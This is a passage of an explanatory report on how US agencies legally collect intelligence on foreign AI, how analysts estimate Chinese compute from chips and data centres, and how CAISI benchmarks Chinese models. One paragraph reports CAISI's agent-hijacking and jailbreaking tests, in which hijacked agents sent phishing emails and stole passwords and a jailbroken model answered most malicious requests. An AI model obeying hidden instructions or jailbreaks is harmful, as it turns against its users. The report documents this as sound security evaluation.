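The rule still prohibits the clearest abuses, such as intercepting the method because an American company had asked for it to cut its costs. Agencies can also limit what they share, for example by warning every threatened company about an attempted theft without describing the thief's own technology. These safeguards work well for security warnings but less well for the military model, because the rule bans only collection *for* commercial advantage, and the supplier's gain would be a by-product of a lawful purpose. Motives are hard to check, so a record of which company received which secret would probably do more to prevent abuse than another statement of purpose.

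### Four cases

Suppose a private Chinese laboratory sends a researcher to California on a work visa. She is not a US person, but agencies can't target her under section 702 while she is in the United States. The FBI would need an ordinary FISA order, and her job at a private company would not be enough to get one. Evidence that she was passing stolen model weights to a Chinese intelligence service might be enough. If she flew home for a holiday, agencies could target her under section 702 while the certification lasted. If she had a green card, she would be a US person, and agencies could not target her under section 702 in either country. They might still collect her emails if she wrote to a colleague in Beijing who was a target. The FBI could also ask her for an interview, which she could refuse.

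If the laboratory stayed in China but rented chips in Virginia from an American cloud provider, section 702 would apply even though the chips are in the United States, because it depends on where the target is. Agencies could target the engineers' accounts and direct the provider to hand over their communications. In 2024 Congress greatly widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help, an expansion Goitein called "dizzying".

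It is less clear how much of a training run counts as a communication. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that, according to Apple, a FISA court order can require content stored in its cloud, subscriber information and connection records. If the laboratory encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the provider can only hand over data it cannot read. A record of how many chips the laboratory rented and for how long might be more useful anyway, since an analyst could estimate the compute from it. But if the laboratory rents the chips through a private subsidiary in Delaware, the customer is a US person and agencies can't target it under section 702.

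The law is simplest when a laboratory publishes its model's weights. Anyone may download them, so an agency or CAISI can test the model as often as it likes without a court order. The ban on commercial espionage is not an obstacle, because published weights are not secret and downloading them is not interception. The agency can share its test results with American companies. If it also wants the unpublished training data or the laboratory's emails about the model, the other rules apply.

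The hardest case may be one in which a company and an agency both want to cooperate. Suppose an American AI company notices thousands of accounts that seem to be distilling its model for a Chinese laboratory, and offers the usage records to the NSA. Trump encouraged such partnerships in NSPM-11, but the records are also about the company's customers. The Congressional Research Service points out that customers can sue a communications provider that improperly discloses their messages or records. The law makes an exception for disclosures that a provider needs to make to protect its own rights or property. A company would have a good claim to that exception if it were reporting the theft of its technology, but not if it handed over every question that Chinese users had asked about rocket engines.

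Some of the accounts may also belong to Americans, and the NSA would then have to follow the Attorney General's procedures on keeping and sharing the records. The company could avoid many of these problems by supplying only the number of accounts, the times they were active and the patterns in their requests, without the text of any conversation. The NSA would need to be careful about asking for more, because if a company searches its records at the government's request, a court may treat the search as the government's own and apply the constitutional limits on searches.

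### Open sources and bought data

Agencies face the fewest legal limits when they use information that anyone can read or buy. Executive Order 14086 requires an agency planning to intercept messages to consider whether it could get the information from less intrusive sources, including public ones, and to give priority to those that are suitable. An agency should therefore have a good reason to intercept an engineer's emails for information that her laboratory has already published.

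Intelligence officers can face more legal limits when they hide their affiliation. An officer can read the proceedings of an American AI conference without permission, but if she joins the society that runs it to meet foreign scientists, she generally has to tell its officials whom she works for. Executive Order 12333 lets an agency make an exception only under approved procedures and only if her secret membership is essential to a lawful purpose. Agencies also need the consent of university officials before signing a research contract with their institution, although they can hide their role in contracts with private companies.

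Data brokers collect and resell information, including personal details that people never knowingly published. An agency interested in foreign AI might buy shipping records to trace chips, which would raise few privacy concerns. It might also buy the location history of phones seen near a laboratory, and some of those phones could belong to visiting Americans. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company. Agencies can argue that they need no warrant to buy similar data from a broker, because the broker sells it voluntarily.

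Privacy groups call this the data broker loophole and want Congress to close it. They argue that the government should not be able to buy information it would otherwise need a court's permission to get. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute called it "incomprehensible" that Congress might renew section 702 without a ban on buying Americans' information from brokers.

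Unlike advertisers, the government can imprison people or refuse them a security clearance. This weakens one argument for letting agencies buy Americans' personal data, which is that a ban would handicap only the American government because advertisers, and presumably foreign spies, can buy the same records. Under a ban, agencies would probably lose little intelligence on foreign AI, provided that they could still buy shipping records and company registers. The ban would be harder to apply to large collections of phone data, because a buyer may not know which phones belong to Americans until after the purchase.

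### Who checks that collection is legal

Courts review only part of this work. The surveillance court approves ordinary FISA orders one by one and section 702 certifications once a year, and it can hold a provider in contempt for disobeying an order to comply. Defendants in criminal cases can challenge section 702 evidence in other courts, as the Hasbajrami case shows. But no court has to approve an operation abroad against a foreign laboratory under Executive Order 12333, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Executive Order 14086 lets foreigners complain about unlawful interception only if they come from a country that the Attorney General has approved, so the process is open to Europeans but not to a researcher in Beijing.

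Inspectors general investigate complaints and audit agencies from within. An analyst who believed her office was passing a Chinese company's secrets to a favoured American one could report it to her inspector general. To take certain complaints directly to the congressional intelligence committees, she would first need the DNI's instructions on how to do so securely, so a slow DNI could delay her. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would let her go ahead if the instructions did not arrive within seven days. Inspectors general are meant to be independent, but a president can remove them, as Trump did with more than a dozen across the government in January 2025.

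The House and Senate intelligence committees can examine secret programmes that most courts never see, including collection abroad. Agencies must give them any new procedures under Executive Order 12333, and they can use the annual intelligence bill to change the rules. But the committees depend on the executive branch for much of what they know and for almost everything they can tell the public. In the spring of 2026, Cotton and Warner, the leaders of the Senate committee, asked the Attorney General and the DNI to publish the court's March order on section 702 within 15 days. The order was still secret in early December, so the public could not read the court's latest ruling on the programme during the debate over renewal.

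## What agencies look for and where they find it

US agencies keep secret most of what they want to know about foreign AI and how they find it out. But outside researchers have published many methods for studying AI programmes, either to track the industry or to work out how governments could detect violations of a future AI treaty. An agency could use nearly all of these methods, along with intercepted messages and recruited sources, which the researchers lack. It is unclear how much any agency uses the published methods.

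### Chips

Analysts want to know how many AI chips a country has, how good they are and who controls them. The supply chain is a good place to start because few companies make the key parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, that makes almost all advanced processors.

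An analyst who knows how much of this memory a chipmaker can get, and how much computing each chip does per gigabyte, can estimate the company's output without seeing its factory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has applied this method to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of that of Nvidia, the leading American designer, so even a large error about smuggling would not change the conclusion that Huawei would be far behind.

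Sales records and company accounts help show where the chips went. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without linking them to a company.

Even an accurate chip count can mislead, because it does not show what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and worse documentation. A data centre full of Huawei chips may therefore be running chatbots while its owner trains new models on Nvidia chips elsewhere, possibly abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning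 Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a common unit.

### Data centres and power

The main questions about a data centre are how much power it can use, whether it is running and who uses it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Building permits and company statements can supply the address and planned capacity.

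Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. Moving fans leave coloured "ghosts" in some pictures because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and cars parked outside a finished building are other signs.

Analysts can easily misread this equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation.

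Official announcements need similar care. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described a new cluster of 100,000 AI "cards" in Zhengzhou, in a hall of only about 2,000 square metres (Li, 2026, *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*). Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 20,000 H100s need at least 4,000 square metres, so 100,000 would need at least ten times the area of that hall. The Chinese cards may be much weaker than H100s, or much more tightly packed. An analyst could therefore badly underrate the site by judging it on floor area, or overrate it by treating every card as an H100.

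National totals are even less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. They counted more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. These totals include ordinary data centres, and Chinese government figures can also mix AI with other computing. For example, Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, cites 633 large data centres in 2023, but only 60 "intelligent computing" centres.

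### People and research

An analyst studying a laboratory's staff wants to know who has trained large models before, who has recently joined or left, and what the managers intend to build. Author lists, job advertisements and conference programmes provide some of this information. Analysts can also learn from noticing that researchers have suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. However, AI researchers stop publishing for more ordinary reasons, such as joining an employer that wants to keep its methods from competitors.

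Little has been published on watching AI researchers. Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included monitoring where researchers work. How intelligence agencies watch researchers is unknown.

Leaks can reveal what managers think. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, discusses Huawei's systems and his company's computing infrastructure. Insiders can be mistaken or boastful, so Tech Buzz China checked his claims against technical papers and supply-chain data. An agency would have to check a recruited source's claims in the same way.

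Research papers often reveal how a model works and what its training cost, but readers can misunderstand the figures. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 hours of chip time, worth about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Allen explained in testimony to the House Science Committee that the figure covered only the final, successful run of the main training phase. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments, so it did not prove, as many commentators thought, that a frontier model no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips. An analyst who wants to know whether a rival could repeat the achievement needs to count those experiments too.

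### Models and their military use

Analysts can test a model that a foreign company has released, but it is harder to learn what the company has kept back. Published test scores and product announcements give some idea, though companies choose what to publish and when.

On military use, agencies look for which units have AI systems, what they use them for and whether the systems work. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchase notices. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related notices from three years. It concludes that the PLA is buying advanced American chips, as well as models trained on American compute or distilled from American models.

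A purchase notice is good evidence of what a unit wanted. It is weaker evidence that the unit received a working system, and very weak evidence that commanders rely on it. The most sensitive purchases probably never appear in public, so a collection of notices may overrepresent office software and logistics.

### Which kinds of collection suit which layer

The US government has not published how it divides this work. The table shows what each kind of collection could reasonably contribute.

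| Layer | Open sources | Satellite images | Intercepted communications | Human sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, customs records, company accounts | Factory construction | Orders and smuggling arrangements | Share of chips that work |
| Data centres and power | Permits, company statements | Size, cooling, progress of construction | Who rents the site | What runs inside |
| People | Papers, job advertisements | Almost nothing | Who works with whom | Plans and morale |
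| Research | Papers and code | Nothing | Unpublished results | Which methods failed, and why |
| Trained models | Released models, test scores | Nothing | Internal test results | Models held back |
| Military use | Purchase notices | Some equipment and bases | Orders and field reports | Whether commanders trust the system |

Satellites are excellent for studying one of the six layers and nearly useless for three others. Human sources can provide information on all six, but an agency may need years to recruit one in the right place, and a single engineer may know only a small part of a project.

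### From cooling towers to a training run

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's computing capacity from satellite images and public records. The calculation below follows theirs up to the chip estimate, then estimates how large a model the site could train.

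The first step is power. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of a building's power supply. Epoch AI predicts what each cooling unit can handle from its type and dimensions, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers use, excluding cooling. The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. Four finished buildings at Horinger have dense cooling and total 286 megawatts. Cottier and Bye left out the campus's north zone, where the buildings look nearly identical but have far fewer cooling towers.

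One of the four buildings was not yet running, and equipment reportedly filled only about 76 percent of the racks in the area. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* therefore puts the power in use at 170 megawatts. An analyst who started with the total electricity supply would get a larger number and have to divide it by about 1.4 to remove cooling and other losses.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a log-normal distribution, 90 percent of estimates would be within a factor of about 1.5, so the true figure for Horinger is probably between 110 and 260 megawatts.

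Satellites can't photograph the chips inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the models it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, with each chip and its share of the other equipment using about 1.5 kilowatts. They checked the result against Huawei's sales and found that Horinger would have used about 11 percent of all 910Cs, which is plausible. But the cooling towers would look the same if Huawei had installed a different chip.

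A 910C does about 0.76 times as much work as an H100, so the whole site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The range reflects uncertainty about the chips as well as error in the power estimate. In total, the chips could perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit arithmetic.

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose they achieve 30 percent of their maximum, with 20 to 40 percent as a reasonable range, and that one laboratory has the entire site for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

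1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ operations

| Step | Best estimate | Approximate 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power in use | 170 megawatts | 110–260 megawatts |
| Chips | 113,000 | 73,000–174,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 36,000–141,000 |
| Maximum operations per second | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.7–2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations in a 100-day run | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7–7.8 × 10²⁶ |

The last range assumes that the errors in the chip estimate and the 30 percent figure are independent. If both errors were as large as possible in the same direction, the range would be 1.2 to 9.6 × 10²⁶.

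As a rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the compute in the best estimate would be enough to train a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token on about 70 trillion tokens of text, with a range of roughly 30 trillion to 130 trillion. An official could safely conclude that the site can train a very large model, but could not tell whether it can train one twice as large as a particular competitor's.

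Two assumptions could matter more than any error in the table. If the laboratory trained in 16-bit arithmetic, as it might have to on these chips, the run would be about half as large. Cottier and Bye also think the campus probably serves many users. If the laboratory could rent only a quarter of it, it would complete about 10²⁶ operations in the same time. Satellite images do not show who the tenants are, so an agency would need a contract, an intercepted message or a source on the staff to identify them.

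The same caution applies to comparisons between countries. Cottier and Bye found that Horinger had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's figure to 5.5 percent. Four companies use Colossus 2, so this ratio does not show how the largest training runs compare. Two other sites in China may also match or slightly exceed Horinger.

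### Why ideas are harder to see than buildings

Better training methods, often called algorithmic progress, let a laboratory get the same performance from less compute. RAND, the research organisation, reports that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a laboratory with a secret eight-month lead in methods would get twice as much from Horinger as its competitors could. A two-year lead would be equivalent to having eight times as many chips, a difference larger than the range of error in the training estimate.

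A data centre is far easier to notice than a new training method. Buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation, so satellites had many chances to photograph them. Engineers can adopt a new training method within weeks and explain it in a short message. Testing it takes chips, but from outside the tests look like any other computing.

Analysts can sometimes infer that a developer has found a new method when its model performs better than its estimated compute should allow. But they have to rule out other explanations, such as distillation, chips rented abroad, test questions that leaked into the training data, or a large error in the compute estimate.

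Unreleased models present a similar problem. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos model to learn what it could do, because outsiders could not try it. This is a slight overstatement, since a spy could also learn a lot from an employee who had seen the test results. Both methods involve secret collection, and American agencies would need them too if a Chinese laboratory did not release its best model.

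### Whether a state could hide a large project

Published estimates suggest that how easily a data centre can be hidden depends mainly on its size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody is trying to conceal them. At that size the cooling equipment looks odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

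The 10-megawatt limit comes from one open-source program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, but four sites are too few to establish an exact limit. Agencies may have better images and methods. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state that worked at concealment might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding numbers near the upper end would be difficult.

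Such a state could build underground or inside an existing industrial plant. Parshall considers a hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about two years. The cluster would draw about 32 megawatts, and Parshall assumes that the host plant would need to use at least five times as much. Only about 50 industrial sites in the United States use that much power, mostly plants such as refineries and steel mills. China has much more heavy industry, so an American analyst would probably have more sites to check there.

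The sea is a less likely place to hide a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a state could power and cool 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed but would struggle to maintain them. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Technicians can replace a faulty cable quickly on land, but with current underwater designs they have to raise the whole capsule.

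A state could also divide the work among many small sites. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the growing success of decentralised training makes inspections harder. Parshall argues that electricity records could still expose the sites. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about as much power as 20 American homes and runs day and night, unlike most businesses. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used similar analysis to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the thefts by more than 80 percent.

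BC Hydro, however, was searching its own network. A cooperative government might give such records to treaty inspectors, but a foreign intelligence agency would have to steal them, a possibility mentioned in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024). A determined state might also avoid drawing power from the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

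Other researchers start from the chips instead of the buildings. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development. It estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

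Applied to the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, those percentages come to between 20,000 and 280,000 chips. By Parshall's figures, even 20,000 H100s would be enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations. The percentages were estimated for a future with many more chips, in which the United States had competently carried out the proposed policies. Since no such agreement exists, hiding chips today is probably easier than the estimate suggests.

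It may be easier still to hide the purpose of a known data centre. A government could reserve part of a commercial site for a secret military model, and the cooling towers and power bills would look the same as before. A search for suspicious buildings could therefore miss the most likely kind of secret project.

The search can also produce false suspicions. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a 1,500-acre military complex could contain a hidden data centre for very advanced AI, because the site is huge, heavily guarded and partly underground. A command bunker would have the same features and is closer to the site's stated purpose. Without signs of unusual cooling or power use, an analyst has little more reason to suspect a hidden data centre there than at any other large military base.

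### Whether open sources are enough

Independent researchers produced the Horinger estimate without secret documents, which is a good argument for relying on open sources. Anyone can check their calculations, and a government can show such evidence to allies or companies without exposing a spy. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements.

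Researchers discovered China's missile silos in commercial satellite images, a success that supporters of open sources can cite. But Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* argues that US officials probably knew about the silos long before and kept quiet to protect their methods. If so, the researchers informed the public, but the government learned little. The same could be true of AI, though ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only a hope that the United States secretly has a credible estimate of China's compute.

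Open sources also leave large gaps. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. More money and more people who read Chinese would narrow that gap, but they would do much less to reveal a laboratory's private plans, unpublished methods or unreleased models. A government can also stop publishing information it knows outsiders rely on, as China could do with military purchase notices.

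Secret sources can also be unreliable. A recruited engineer may exaggerate to please the agency, and an intercepted message may contain a manager's boast. Agencies can catch some of these errors by checking the claims against public evidence. If a source claims that a laboratory has 200,000 chips at a site whose cooling could support only 50,000, the source is probably wrong, or the chips are somewhere else.

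It makes sense for agencies to use open sources first for chips and buildings, and to save secret collection for what open sources cannot reveal. This would free scarce spies and translators from confirming what a commercial satellite has already photographed. But if someone is trying to hide a site, an agency may need every method it has.

There is some evidence that the US government believes secret collection adds to what is openly available. A new CIA unit briefs American AI companies on where Chinese AI work is advancing or struggling, according to a Washington Post report covered in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026). One current and two former officials confirmed the programme, according to *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (TechSpot, 2026). Those companies can already read Chinese papers, test Chinese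 models and buy satellite images, so they would have little use for briefings that contained nothing else.

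## Testing foreign models and measuring the gap

Once a foreign company releases a model, a government can test it directly instead of inferring its quality from chips and cooling towers. Testers can give it and American models the same thousands of tasks, and repeat the tests if anyone doubts the results. CAISI has published tests of Chinese models since September 2025. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months.

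### From published weights to a score

The simplest way to test a commercial model is to query it over the internet, but the developer can then see every question, change the model between tests, or add filters outside the model. A tester who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere avoids these problems. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers they controlled. They did not use Z.ai's own service, and they warn that results there might differ, especially on security.

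Running the weights properly takes skill, because a wrong setting can make a good model look mediocre. CAISI's staff first checked their set-up by reproducing two of the scores that Z.ai had published. They used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. For the mathematics tests, they also used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to explain its answer and state how confident it was. Without that prompt, scores fell by 5 to 10 percent, which is more than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models on the same tests.

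Most of the testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. Some consist of exam questions, while others require the model to work as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as a command line. CAISI gives each model the same simple agent software and a similar limit on the text it can process, so that a model doesn't score higher just because its developer built better tools around it.

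### The first evaluations

Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI published its first evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

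Much of the evaluation concerned risks to the models' users. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

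Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". They do show a clear American lead, but poor resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence about how advanced a laboratory is. Its engineers may have been able to fix the problem but spent their time on something else.

The second evaluation covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Whether Kimi K2 Thinking outperformed gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on cybersecurity depended on which of two benchmarks was used. It led by 50.5 percent to 42.2 percent on CVE-Bench but trailed by 40.0 percent to 49.5 percent on Cybench.

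Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in CAISI's set when the questions were in Chinese, compared with 7 percent when they were in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, which it chose before seeing the results.

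The cybersecurity benchmark has 285 hard "capture the flag" problems, in which the model must break into a program to find hidden text. For software engineering, models must fix real faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) and rewrite a tool in another programming language (PortBench). The two science benchmarks contain olympiad and graduate-level questions. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and the three mathematics benchmarks come from competitions for strong high school students.

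PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used are not public. This matters because a model can score well on a test by remembering the questions and answers if they were in the internet text it was trained on. CAISI wrote PortBench itself, while the ARC Prize Foundation supplied the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few other organisations may have seen.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
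|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
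| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are OpenAI models, and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only some of the problems. It judged V4 Pro about as capable overall as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

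CAISI's table helps explain the disagreement. On six of the nine benchmarks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, averaging 87.8 percent to 87.2. On the other three, the cybersecurity test and the two unpublished benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 40.7 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3. Anyone who saw only the first six would have concluded that DeepSeek had nearly caught up.

The six benchmarks are less informative than they look, because half of them are mathematics tests on which every model scored at least 90 percent. V4 Pro's five-point lead over Opus 4.6 on OTIS-AIME-2025 amounts to only one or two problems, since the test has 30. The three other benchmarks aren't conclusive on their own either, because they may measure what DeepSeek's engineers neglected better than they measure general ability.

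### How scores become months

A plain average of the scores would depend heavily on how many easy tests it included. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, from a large table of which models solved which tasks. In the general form of the method, the chance that a model solves a task is:

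chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has exactly a 50 percent chance of solving the task. A model half a point above the difficulty has a 73 percent chance if a is 2, but only 56 percent if a is 0.5. CAISI uses the same a for every task because this version of the method is the simplest and predicts results well.

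The following invented example has 100 easy tasks (b = 0), 100 medium ones (b = 1) and 100 hard ones (b = 2), with a = 1 for every task.

| Model | Released | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic A | January 2025 | 60 | 35 | 17 | 112 | 0.4 |
| Domestic B | July 2025 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Domestic C | January 2026 | 83 | 65 | 40 | 188 | 1.6 |
| Foreign | January 2026 | 69 | 45 | 23 | 137 | 0.8 |

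The analyst finds the foreign model's ability by looking for the θ at which the formula predicts 137 correct answers. When θ is 0.8, the chances of a correct answer are 69, 45 and 23 percent, which gives 137 correct answers in total. The domestic models improved by 1.2 points in 12 months, or 0.1 a month, so a straight line through them reaches 0.8 in May 2025. The foreign model appeared in January 2026, so it is eight months behind.

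An analyst who distrusted the line could instead look for the date when a domestic company first released a model at least as good. That was July 2025, when model B appeared, which reduces the lag to six months. Both answers are correct, but they differ because models improve in jumps with each release, while the line is drawn as if progress were steady.

Even if the analyst knew the difficulty of every task exactly, chance would still leave a 95 percent margin of error of about two and a half months either way with 300 tasks, and nearly seven months with 41 tasks of the same mix. The simple version of the method also ignores which tasks a model solved. A foreign model that solved 85 easy, 42 medium and 10 hard tasks would also total 137 and get the same θ, although the difference would matter to an official worried about the hardest tasks.

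CAISI sets this scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, so abstract reasoning, with one benchmark, counts as much as mathematics, with three.

These figures also give a rough idea of the margin of error. If American companies took about eight months to gain those 460 points, they gained almost 60 a month, so V4 Pro's margin of 28 points equals only half a month of progress. The choice of tasks and the shape of the trend could easily matter more. Progress was also uneven, with more than half of the 460 points coming in the last two months or so, between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. If American progress keeps speeding up, a Chinese company could stay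 eight months behind while the gap in capability keeps growing.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and later models

CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, three weeks after the model's release. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which implies lags of about six and four months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

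The estimated gap between Chinese and American models fell from eight months to six in one spring, but some of this apparent progress may come from a change of tests. The 15 benchmarks behind the new estimate did not include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst, and did include a new cybersecurity test. The two Chinese models scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they both took. Matching a model to one earlier American model is also cruder than comparing trend lines.

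Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited what the testers could run.

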